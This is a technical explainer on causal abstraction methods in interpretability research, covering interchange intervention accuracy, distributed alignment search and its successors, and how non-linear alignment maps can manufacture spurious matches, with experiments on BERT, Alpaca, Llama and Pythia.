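IIA is usually computed from only the network's top answer. This makes scores easy to understand, but a near miss counts as a complete failure. In the failed AND swap described above, the patch raises the sum of the hidden activations from 0.55 to 0.95, most of the way to the threshold of 1, yet it scores the same as a patch with no effect. A very small change can also count as a full success if it flips a close decision.

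An experimenter can instead measure the probability that the network gives to the predicted answer. This picks up partial effects, but it also penalises a network for low confidence. A network that gives its correct answers a probability of 0.7 on ordinary inputs will rarely do better after a patch. The experimenter therefore needs to compare the score with the same measure taken without a patch, with a random patch, and on ordinary inputs whose correct answer is the predicted one.

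Methods that find subspaces by training generally use probabilities, because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Researchers then usually report top-answer IIA, which is not quite what the method optimised.

### One variable or several

Méloux and colleagues define IIA separately for each variable in the summary. An experimenter can also patch several variables in one run, each from its own source. Suppose the summary of the adder has a second variable, W, which copies Z. If the base is (2, 3, 4), and the experimenter takes S from (7, 1, 5) and W from (0, 6, 9), the summary predicts 8 + 9 = 17. The network returns 12 if only the S patch works and 14 if only the W patch works.

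Joint swaps can expose faults that single swaps miss. For example, an adder might keep a spare copy of the three digits and compute its answer from the copy only when both S and W disagree with it. It would pass any test that swaps only one value, because the other value still comes from the base and agrees with the copy. Swapping both would usually make it return the base's own answer.

The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues extends the IIA formula to this case by averaging over every base and every combination of sources. Two sources and 1,000 inputs give a billion combinations, so the average has to be estimated from a sample. The no-patch rate also has to be recalculated. For random digits, it is 5.5% when both variables change, compared with 6.7% for S alone. Reporting a separate score for each patch also helps, because a failed joint swap does not show which variable caused the failure.

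### An early test on natural language

Before IIA existed, Geiger and colleagues applied swaps to natural language inference in a 2021 paper that built on a study from the year before. This demanding task involves deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used an artificial dataset whose sentences combine quantifiers, negation and modifiers, such as "every baker eats no bread".

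The researchers trained two networks on the test. BERT, an early transformer, reached 88.5% accuracy on the hardest version, while a BiLSTM, an older type of network, reached only 46%. They wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the procedure that generated the correct labels. That procedure works up a tree, comparing matching words in the two sentences, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences.

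For each intermediate comparison in the tree, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases, the researchers wrote a summary with that comparison as its only intermediate variable. They could not search the whole network, so they chose candidate locations by hand and would have missed a value stored anywhere else. For the object noun phrases, they chose the positions of the adjective and noun in each sentence, plus the special tokens that mark the start of the input and separate the sentences.

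The experiment used a sample of 1,000 inputs that the network answered correctly and ran all one million ordered swaps between them for each variable and location. Because the sample excludes inputs the network got wrong, the BiLSTM results cover a much narrower part of the task than the BERT results.

They scored a location by the size of the largest set of inputs on which the match was perfect. To find this set, they built a graph with a point for each input, joined two points if the swap succeeded in both directions, and looked for the largest group in which every point was joined to every other.

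With this score alone, locations that do nothing would still get credit. In the three-digit adder, 100 of the 1,000 inputs have X + Y = 9. Swaps among them never change the predicted answer, so an irrelevant neuron would match on all 100 and score 10%. The researchers therefore counted a set only if it contained at least one successful swap that should change the answer. This excludes locations that do nothing, but most swaps in a qualifying set could still be uninformative.

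For almost every variable, the researchers found a substantial set of inputs on which the summary matched BERT perfectly. The sets for the BiLSTM were much smaller. The best location for the object noun phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence. Probes could read the same relation at nearly every location the researchers tested, but swaps succeeded at only a few. This is good evidence that BERT uses several of these comparisons on some inputs. It is weaker evidence for the tree as a whole, because the researchers tested each variable in a separate summary, and the inputs that matched perfectly may differ between variables.

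The advantage of a perfect set is that the summary holds for every sampled input inside it. But the researchers choose the set after seeing which swaps succeed, and the result includes no rule for telling whether a new input belongs to it. Pîslar and colleagues call the score "too rigid" because one failed swap breaks a perfect match. An average over swaps is also more practical because researchers can estimate it from a random sample of pairs without testing every pair in a set.

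The two scores can diverge widely. Suppose 1% of the swaps among 1,000 inputs fail, so that IIA is 99%. If all the failures involve the same five inputs, the other 995 form a perfect set. If the failures are scattered at random, the largest perfect set will almost certainly contain fewer than 250 inputs. The old score exaggerates the damage in the scattered case, while IIA is the same in both cases. The difference between the cases matters for later methods that divide the inputs among several summaries.

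## Finding the subspace that carries a variable

Swapping whole neurons works only if the network keeps a variable in neurons of its own. Take again the two neurons whose activations $a$ and $b$ store $S = a + b$ and $Z = a - b$. Suppose the base has S = 3 and Z = 3, so its activations are (3, 0), and the source has S = 9 and Z = 1, so its activations are (5, 4). An experimenter who wants to change S alone can swap three groups of neurons:

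| Neurons swapped | Activations after the swap | S | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| The second | (3, 4) | 7 | −1 |
| Both | (5, 4) | 9 | 1 |

None of these swaps sets S to 9 while leaving Z at 3, which would require activations of (6, 3). An experimenter who can only swap neurons might conclude that the layer does not hold S.

Even when a suitable group of neurons exists, it can be hard to find. A layer of 16 neurons has 12,870 possible groups of eight, and a layer of 768 has far too many groups to test every one.

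Geiger and colleagues addressed both problems in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS swaps values along directions in activation space and finds those directions by gradient descent.

### The algorithm

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k. Start from a random rotation matrix, R.
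2. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations at the chosen place.
3. Multiply both sets of activations by R, which expresses them in new coordinates.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source.
5. Multiply the result by the inverse of R, which turns it back into ordinary activations, and run the remaining layers.
6. Compare the output with the summary's prediction, and adjust R slightly so that the predicted answer becomes more probable.
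7. Repeat from step 2 with other pairs of inputs.

The network's weights and the summary stay fixed throughout. Only R changes. Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula:

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(D_k R\,h_s + (I - D_k)\,R\,h_b\big)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, and $h'$ is the activation the network receives in their place. $D_k$ keeps the first k coordinates and zeroes the rest, and $I - D_k$ does the opposite.

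The loss, which training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the summary's prediction:

$$\mathrm{Loss}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

$p_R(\ldots)$ is the probability that the patched network gives to the answer the summary predicts. A swap that gives this answer a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that gives it a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Unlike a probe, which is trained to read the variable correctly, R is trained only to make swaps change the network's output as the summary predicts.

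Since a rotation preserves lengths and angles, the formula simplifies. If A contains the first k rows of R, then:

$$h' = h_b + A^{\top}A\,(h_s - h_b)$$

The swap projects the difference between source and base onto the subspace and adds the projection to the base. Rotating the k directions within the subspace doesn't change the result, so DAS identifies the subspace, but the individual coordinates within it need not mean anything.

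### A rotation by 20 degrees

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with another small network that computes AND. Its first layer turns the input through 20°:

$$h_1 = 0.940x_1 - 0.342x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.342x_1 + 0.940x_2$$

The network outputs True if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). As before, the summary has one variable for each input, which copies that input's value. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Setting the first variable to its source value makes both variables 1, so the summary predicts True.

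| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.342 | 0.940 | 0.60 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.598 | 1.282 | 1.88 | True |
| Base after swapping $h_1$ | 0.598 | 0.940 | 1.54 | False |
| Base after swapping the first rotated coordinate | 0.598 | 1.282 | 1.88 | True |

To get the last row, the experimenter turns both pairs of activations back by 20°. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1), which are the original inputs. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and turning this forward by 20° gives the activations in the table.

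Over all 32 swaps, aligning the variables with the two neurons gives an IIA of 94%, because two swaps fail, while the rotated coordinates give 100%. We know the right angle here from the weights, but DAS would have to learn it. With no rotation, the sum after the failed swap is 1.54. Rotating by 10° raises it to 1.74 and by 20° to 1.88, so gradient descent can improve the angle in small steps. At 30°, a swap of the second variable fails, which penalizes rotating R too far.

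### Where to look and how much to swap

Because DAS does not choose the layer or token position, researchers usually train a separate rotation at each of many places and show the scores as a grid. This can be quick. For example, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trained one direction for every layer and every position in its sentence templates, with 100 steps of four examples each.

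The best score in a large grid tends to be somewhat too high, because chance partly determines which location scores highest. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing the location using one set of input pairs and scoring it on another.

The swap may move only part of the variable if k is too small, and may also move other information from the source if k is too large. When k equals the width of the layer, the swap replaces everything. Researchers often use k = 1 for yes-or-no variables. Others try several sizes, but the best-scoring size may mean little if the scores are close. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) looked for a subspace that separates correct from incorrect statements, and its scores for GPT-2 ranged only from 0.735 to 0.762 for sizes between 1 and 32. Its swaps were also judged by whether they flipped the prediction of a classifier trained on stored activations, so they did not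 test whether the running model uses the subspace.

Held-out pairs matter more for DAS than for a hand-picked group of neurons, because DAS can fit many parameters to the training pairs. Specifying a k-dimensional subspace in a layer of n neurons takes k(n − k) numbers. For 256 dimensions out of 768, that is 131,072, and Geiger and colleagues fitted some subspaces of this size to 10,000 training examples. New pairs test the subspace only mildly if they come from the same sentences and templates as the training pairs. Using words or sentence patterns that never appeared in training makes the test harder.

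A summary with several variables needs a subspace for each, and DAS can learn them together by giving each variable its own block of rotated coordinates. During training, Geiger and colleagues swapped either one block or two, taking the values for each block from a separate source input.

Using a rotation assumes that a linear map that preserves angles can isolate the variable. Suppose two neurons hold S + Z and Z, and later layers subtract the second from the first to recover S. With the same values as before, the base has activations (6, 3) and the source has (10, 1). A swap that preserves Z must leave the second neuron unchanged, so it can replace only the first. This gives (10, 3), from which later layers compute S as 7 instead of 9. No rotation isolates S in this layer, although a linear map that does not preserve angles would. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes a related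 point about language models, citing work in which the directions that reveal a concept differ from those that change it.

A failed search is weak evidence that a variable is absent. The network may store the variable in a form that no rotation can separate, or training the rotation may have stopped at a poor solution.

### Learning k with a soft mask

For a layer of 1,024 neurons, trying every possible k would take 1,024 searches. Gradient descent cannot adjust k directly, because it works by making small changes and k must be a whole number. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues developed for their study of Alpaca, replaces k with a boundary, B, that can take any value.

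Each rotated coordinate then gets a weight between 0 and 1. For a single variable that starts at the first coordinate, and leaving out a similar factor for the lower edge, coordinate $i$ has the weight:

$$m_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{B - i}{\beta}\right)$$

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The patched coordinate is a blend, with a share $m_i$ from the source and the rest from the base. The temperature β controls how sharp the boundary is. With B = 2.5, the first five weights are:

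| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight when β = 1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Weight when β = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

While β is large, moving B slightly changes every weight, so gradient descent can adjust the subspace's width. Wu and colleagues lower β during training until the weights are close to 0 or 1, then round them before scoring, so the final test is an ordinary swap with no blending.

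In the successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the layer, or roughly 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions. In the unsuccessful runs, the boundary shrank to zero. A few hundred dimensions seems like a lot for a yes-or-no variable. The published loss does not penalize width, so the learned subspace may well be larger than necessary.

### Equality

The first DAS experiments, in 2023, used the task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. This time, Geiger and colleagues trained the network instead of building it by hand. It had three layers, represented each shape as a random vector, and reached 100% accuracy, including on shapes that were not in its training data.

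The researchers compared three summaries. The first has a variable for whether each pair matches, the second has one for the first pair only, and the third records just the identity of the first shape. The table gives the best IIA in the network's first layer. The "closest neurons" column comes from rounding the learned rotation to the nearest assignment of whole neurons.

| Summary | DAS | Search over groups of neurons | Closest neurons |
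|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| First pair only | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Identity of the first shape | 52% | 50% | 46% |

The labels were balanced, so a score near 50% is no better than chance. The search considered only groups of neighbouring neurons, so a scattered group may score better. Even so, the gap between DAS and the alternatives is large.

In the 16-neuron network, the summary with both pairs scored 88% with one dimension per variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight, where the two variables together fill the whole layer. The same summary scored at most 67% in the second layer and 53% in the third, perhaps because the network had already begun to combine the two comparisons.

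### A variable or its ingredients

The second experiment used BERT, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differed in one word, which was more general or more specific in the second, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". About half of the examples contained a negation, which reverses the answer. The summary has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, and another for whether there is a negation.

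DAS again reached 100%, in the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, with 256 dimensions for each variable. Rounding the rotation to whole neurons lowered the score to 51%. The paper also reports a search over neuron groups, but all nine scores match those for the equality task. This looks like a copying error, so the equality task gives the safer comparison.

Geiger and colleagues then froze the subspace for word entailment and ran DAS again inside it, looking for a smaller subspace that carried the identity of just one of the words. They found one with an IIA of 97–98%. The subspace that had appeared to carry entailment therefore seemed to hold the two words separately, before the network had compared them.

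The three-digit adder shows why the first test could not detect this. With base (2, 3, 4) and source (7, 1, 5), the summary predicts 8 + 4 = 12 when S takes its value from the source. If the subspace holds the sum X + Y, the swap brings in an 8. If it holds X and Y separately, the swap brings in a 7 and a 1, which the later layers add to get the same 8. Every swap of the whole subspace succeeds in both cases because X and Y always come from the same source. In the second case, swapping only the part that holds X gives 7 + 3 + 4 = 14, which shows that the network has not yet added X and Y.

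A subspace can therefore appear to carry a variable when it actually carries the inputs from which that variable is computed. In one sense, the summary is still true, because its author may merge the two words into one variable if the later layers respond only to the relation between them. But a perfect IIA does not support the claim that BERT has worked out the relation by layer 9, which is how people tend to read "layer 9 represents entailment".

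When Geiger and colleagues ran the same check on the equality network, they found no trace of the first shape's identity inside the subspace for the first pair, with scores of 50–51%. They conclude that this network does represent the abstract relation. However, the check can find only the ingredients that someone thinks to look for. The entailment task also has just two answers, and the new word was always more general or more specific than the word it was paired with, so a subspace that carried only how general each word is might pass just as well as one that carried the word itself.

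### Alpaca and the price range

Boundless DAS made such tests practical on a model with 7 billion parameters. In the price task, the two summaries that compare the amount with one or both limits of the range scored higher than the others.

In the grid, the two better summaries had high scores around the tenth layer, shortly after the amount. These fell over the next few tokens and rose again at the last one. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca works out the comparisons soon after it reads the amount and later copies the results to the position from which it answers.

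They then tested whether the subspaces worked beyond the prompts used to find them:

- **A new price range:** they trained a subspace for the left-boundary summary on the range $5.49 to $8.49. It scored 94% there and 95% on the range $2.51 to $5.51.
- **Irrelevant text:** with random sentences in front of the instruction, the two-boundary summary scored 83%, about the same as Alpaca's own accuracy of 84%.
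- **New answer words:** the score was also 83% when the instruction asked for "True" or "False" in place of "yes" or "no". It fell mainly in the last few layers at the final token, where Alpaca is presumably already choosing its answer word.

The new price range also helps test whether the subspace simply carries the amount. If it did, swapping in a source amount above the whole range would make Alpaca answer no, while the left-boundary summary would often predict yes. With uniformly random amounts, such a subspace would agree with the summary on about 83% of swaps in the first range and 62% in the second. The actual scores were much higher, so this explanation is probably wrong. However, the subspace would pass all these tests if it carried a separate copy of the amount that Alpaca uses only to check the lower limit. To rule that out, someone would need to look inside the subspace, as Geiger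 and colleagues did with BERT.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

If a model encodes many facts about Paris, replacing all of them with the facts about Tokyo will change the continent from Europe to Asia, but it will also change the language, the country and the time zone. This swap would get a perfect score on a test of the continent alone.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for this problem, therefore make two demands of each swap. Suppose the target is the continent, the source is a sentence about Tokyo, and the base is a prompt about Paris:

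- **Cause** is the share of swaps in which the target attribute changes correctly. After "Paris is in the continent of", the model should answer "Asia".
- **Isolation** is the share of swaps in which another attribute stays the same, averaged over the other attributes. After "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French".

The final score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. A patch that does nothing scores 0% on cause and 100% on isolation. One that replaces the city entirely scores about 100% on cause and 0% on isolation. Both average about 50%, so this is the baseline for the final score.

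The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least 500 examples of each. Its two held-out tests use new entities and new prompts. In the entity test, for example, a subspace trained on Paris and Tokyo must work on other cities. Huang and colleagues extended DAS to multi-task DAS, which trains the subspace both to change the target attribute and to leave the others unchanged. It did best of the methods they tried on Llama2-7B.

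A perfect score may be impossible, because a model might look up a city's country first and then work out the continent from it. Changing the country to Japan would then change the continent too, however well the search worked. Huang and colleagues treat such failures as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge.

### DAS, neurons and sparse autoencoders

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), makes the broadest comparison of methods. One of the main methods it compares with DAS is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers train SAEs without specifying which variables to look for. But Mueller and colleagues used the high-level summary to learn which SAE features to swap, and did the same for neurons.

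The table shows three of the tests on Llama-3.1 8B. Each cell gives the average IIA over the model's layers, followed by the best layer.

| Method | Position of the right answer | Country of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% / 91% | 58% / 64% | 54% / 65% |
| Selected neurons | 66% / 73% | 53% / 59% | 47% / 58% |
| Selected SAE features | 58% / 65% | 50% / 57% | 38% / 55% |
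| All neurons | 46% / 68% | 47% / 53% | 35% / 45% |

The first column comes from multiple-choice questions. In the summary, the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. If the source's answer is second in its list, a swap should make the model output the letter that is second in the base's list. The letters differ between the two prompts, so a subspace that carries the answer letter instead of the position fails this test.

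Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS performs best overall and that SAE features are no better than neurons. One exception is addition in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, where selected neurons scored higher than DAS, though all the scores were close to chance. DAS has an advantage because it is the only method that uses the summary to build its features, and Mueller and colleagues call it a "skyline", or target, for the other methods. Their result supports using DAS to find a particular variable, but it is less informative about using SAEs to discover variables that nobody has thought of.

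The "country" column comes from a version of RAVEL in which half the swaps should change the output and half should not. The best score, 64%, is modest against a baseline of about 50%.

The results for addition are the most relevant to models that rely on many partial rules. The high-level summary adds digits as people do on paper, with a variable for whether to carry a one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry of 1 with the source's carry of 0 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. Llama often did not give that answer, even with the intervention at the best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that a linear subspace cannot capture. Having no carry variable would fit the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in a closely related model, but we can't tell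 from a low score alone which explanation is right.

### Successors

Later versions of DAS automate more of the search or loosen its assumptions. HyperDAS, from 2025, uses a second network to choose where to intervene, so researchers do not have to test every position. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on two entries that added non-linear functions to DAS. On the country test with Llama, both raised the average score from 58% to 70%. Only one was tested on the carry variable, and it did no better than ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible non-linear map may itself learn to compute the variable, even if the model never does.

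Some recent studies compare each learned subspace with a control. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports only how far the subspace's score exceeds those of a random subspace and a simpler patch. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), a study of negation, tests whether disrupting the learned subspace does more harm than disrupting a random one of the same size.

The models in the main comparisons are still small by current standards. The largest in both *MIB* and the 2025 shared task has 8 billion parameters, only slightly more than Alpaca. DAS requires access to a model's activations and to gradients through the model's later layers, so outside researchers cannot run it on models whose weights are private.

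## Checking whether the search itself produced the match

Some successors to DAS replace the rotation with a non-linear alignment map. That map may itself compute the variable, so that swaps succeed even though the network doesn't use the variable.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit that shows how this can happen. The task is the one with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The circuit stores two values, P and R, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. P records whether the first pair matches, but the rest of the circuit never uses it. R is the final answer, which the circuit works out directly from all four shapes and copies to the output.

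The summary under test has two variables, P for whether the first pair matches and Q for whether the second does, and compares them. The circuit has no Q, but an alignment map can create one by replacing (P, R) with (P, Q), because the second pair matches exactly when P and R are equal. The inverse map sets R to 1 if P and Q are equal and to 0 otherwise.

Suppose both pairs match in the base, and the first pair does not match in the source. A swap of P then goes as follows:

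1. The map turns the base's values, P = 1 and R = 1, into P = 1 and Q = 1.
2. The experimenter replaces P with the source's value, which gives P = 0 and Q = 1.
3. The inverse map turns these into P = 0 and R = 0, and the circuit outputs 0.

The summary also predicts 0, and every other swap succeeds too. But if the experimenter changes P in the circuit without using the map, R and the output both stay at 1. The inverse map compares P with Q, which the circuit never does. No rotation could have made this comparison, because checking whether two values are equal is not a linear operation.

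### With a free enough map, every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this result. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real number.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
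3. For every layer and every possible answer, some set of activations in that layer makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task passes every interchange intervention on any network that solves it, as long as the alignment map can be any invertible function within each layer.

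The first four assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in a model whose layers are narrow compared with its vocabulary, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The three-digit adder shows how the proof works. Suppose the map gives each of the 1,000 inputs a code number and writes it in two coordinates of a layer. The base (2, 3, 4) becomes (234, 234), and the source (7, 1, 5) becomes (715, 715). We assign the first coordinate to S = X + Y, which we can compute by adding the first two digits of the code.

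Swapping S gives (715, 234). No input produces this pair, because the two codes always agree in an ordinary run. The map's designer can therefore choose which activations the pair turns back into, and picks ones that make the network output 7 + 1 + 4 = 12, as the summary predicts.

Each of these 999,000 mixed pairs needs its own set of activations for the map to stay invertible. Enough distinct sets always exist, because a tiny change to a set of activations leaves the network's top answer the same.

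The same network also passes the test for adding Y and Z first. The designer only has to choose a map that turns (715, 234) back into activations at which the network outputs 2 + 1 + 5 = 8. In both cases the map has already computed the answer, and the network only outputs it.

### Flexible maps on trained and untrained networks

The proof does not show that training would find such a map. To test whether it would, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, they swapped whole neurons, which they selected one at a time. The linear map is the rotation used in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible network, in which each layer can be undone exactly.

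The first experiment repeated the original DAS experiment on equality, using a network of the same size with an accuracy above 99%. The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, the scores for the two summaries that use equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiment. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, both summaries scored close to 100% in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the kind of map.

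Sutter and colleagues then ran the search on untrained equality networks with random weights. Their most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80% for the summary with both equality variables, where guessing scores about 50%. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the task's inputs are real-valued vectors and the untrained networks cannot solve it. The result is therefore separate evidence that a search can produce a high score by itself.

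One summary, whose only variable is a copy of the first shape, scored near 50% with the identity, linear and non-linear maps. Further experiments suggested that the network's activations do contain the first shape, but that the reversible network was too small to use it. To pass, the map itself would probably have had to compare the copied shape with the second one.

The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification, such as completing "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The summary has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. Here the order is reversed, so the answer is the first name. If a swap replaces "reversed" with "same order" from another sentence, the model should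 answer "Kristi".

Sutter and colleagues intervened in the middle layer of models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task. With the non-linear map, the summary scored 100% on models of every size with random weights. The map could also align the summary with the trained 31-million and 70-million models, which cannot do the task, although these scored lower than their untrained versions.

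Across checkpoints of the largest model, the result depended on the map. The model started to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. The linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

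A model can fail a task and still score 100% on IIA, and the proof suggests why. In an ordinary run, the inverse map exactly undoes the map, so the model gives its own wrong answer. After a swap, the inverse map can produce activations that lead to the right answer. IIA counts only runs with a swap, so it doesn't reflect the wrong answers in ordinary runs. An IIA far above the model's ordinary accuracy is therefore a warning sign. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that IIA with a linear map exceeded the model's accuracy too, and they suggest that the linear map may also partly learn the task.

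A search can also gain freedom to produce a match by choosing where to intervene. In HyperDAS, a network makes this choice, and if it receives both inputs, the choice could depend on the answer the summary predicts. Sutter and colleagues cite the HyperDAS paper as one of those raising the concern that these methods may add information to the network they are meant to explain.

### How much the theorem proves

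The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. In the adder, the map amounts to a table with an entry for each mixed pair, and filling in half of the table doesn't determine the other half. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

The trained maps generalised to some extent, since the reported scores come from test data that the search had not used. But when the training and test sentences contained entirely different names, the learned map scored poorly in testing. This suggests that the map had learned how to produce particular names, when it was supposed to find where the model stores their order.

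In their reply, Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. The usual response is to tighten the definition. Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some invertible map makes it pass the test, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. They add that implementation in this minimal sense may explain very little.

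On their view, a good explanation must also predict what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, because people rarely want to explain only a fixed list of its past answers. An algorithm helps with such predictions only if the network itself sorts new inputs into the algorithm's variables, and a map built to fit old inputs gives no reason to expect that.

The appeal to control seems to me a weak defence of unrestricted maps, since the adder's map gets an output of 12 by picking activations that already produce 12, which requires no knowledge of S. The appeal to prediction is more useful because researchers can test it, as they did in the experiment with new names. But it does not tell them in advance which maps to allow, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right limits to vary with the kind of system and the kind of task.

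They also write that the maps were so hard to find that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This fits the result for the summary that copies the first shape, but not the scores near 100% for the other summaries, so the difficulty of the search gives little reason to rule out that the search itself produced the match.

### Should the map be linear?

The simplest limit is to allow only rotations. A rotation of 16 neurons has just 120 adjustable numbers, so it cannot be adjusted separately for each mixed state, and the theorem does not apply to it.

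There is also reason to expect linear encodings, because most operations in a network begin with weighted sums, so later layers can easily use a quantity that lies along a fixed direction. Neuroscientists often make the same assumption about brains. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax, among other things. But these studies assumed linearity from the start, so they could not have found anything else. Geiger and colleagues also say that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly.

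Smaller networks do provide examples. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to repeat what they had read. As Geiger and colleagues describe the result, the networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. If the same symbol appeared twice, both copies lay along one line, so swapping that direction would change both, and no rotation could separate them.

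Other supposed counterexamples are weaker. Sutter and colleagues cite language models that place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. DAS can handle the circle by using two dimensions, which lets it swap the whole plane the circle lies in. Later work also found a linear representation of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, where an early study had reported a non-linear one.

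Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is linearly encoded. Otherwise, they say, the map's accuracy may have to be weighed against its complexity, but they know of no principled way to do this. Research on probes ran into the same problem years earlier, because a powerful enough probe can learn the answer itself. One partial solution is to report scores for maps of several sizes. In the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint. Comparing sizes was more informative, because the size needed for a perfect score fell during training.

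The choice between a rotation and a non-linear map matters especially for aggregate variables. Suppose a model holds the outputs of 50 partial rules for subtraction and never combines them before it produces an answer. A non-linear map could read all 50, compute the difference, and turn a swapped difference back into activations that give the predicted answer. The test would then show that the model holds the information needed to compute the difference, but not that it treats that information as one variable. A rotation is much less able to do this, so a high score from a rotation is stronger evidence that the model uses a single variable.

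I would therefore start with a linear map. But even a linear search can create some of the effect it reports, so it still needs controls.

### Running the search on a network that cannot do the task

One control is to repeat the search on a network of the same design with random weights, preferably using several different sets of weights. Everything else should stay the same, including the layer, the number of dimensions, the kind of map, the training pairs and the number of training steps.

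Suppose guessing scores 50%, the trained network scores 95%, and the random network scores 90%. The search can then achieve most of the apparent success without any trained mechanism, so the 95% is poor evidence for the summary. If the random network scores 55% instead, it looks much less likely that the search itself produced the match.

Linear searches do not always pass this control. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) used *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 tasks based on English grammar, to test DAS and found that it had some effect on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters even before training. They note that the Alpaca researchers had also found substantial effects in a randomly initialised model.

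A flexible map can fit a random network unusually easily, because a random network tends to preserve its whole input, while a trained network may discard details it does not need. This may partly explain why the small Pythia models scored lower after training. If a random network scores high, the trained network's score cannot show that the summary is true, though the summary may still be true.

When checkpoints are available, researchers can also run the search on one saved just before the network learned the task, since it is closer to the final network than random weights are. They should have less confidence in the summary if the score is already high at that checkpoint, and more if the score rises as the network learns the task, as the linear score did in Pythia.

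### Replacing the variable or the answers with arbitrary ones

Another control keeps the trained network but gives the search a target we have no reason to expect the network to support. In one *CausalGym* task, the model should continue a sentence with "he" or "she". For the control, Arora and colleagues replaced "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give", and trained DAS to make the model produce those words.

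They measure the effect of a swap with a log odds-ratio. Suppose the model prefers "he" to "she" by 9 to 1 before the swap, and "she" to "he" by 9 to 1 afterwards. The odds have changed by a factor of 81, so the effect is the natural logarithm of 81, or about 4.4. A swap that changes nothing scores 0. To get a method's overall effect, they take the effect at the best position in each layer and average across layers.

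Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control. Arora and colleagues compared DAS with several other ways of choosing a single direction, including a linear probe. The results below are averages over all the tasks:

| Model size | DAS: effect | Probe: effect | DAS: selectivity | Probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
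| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
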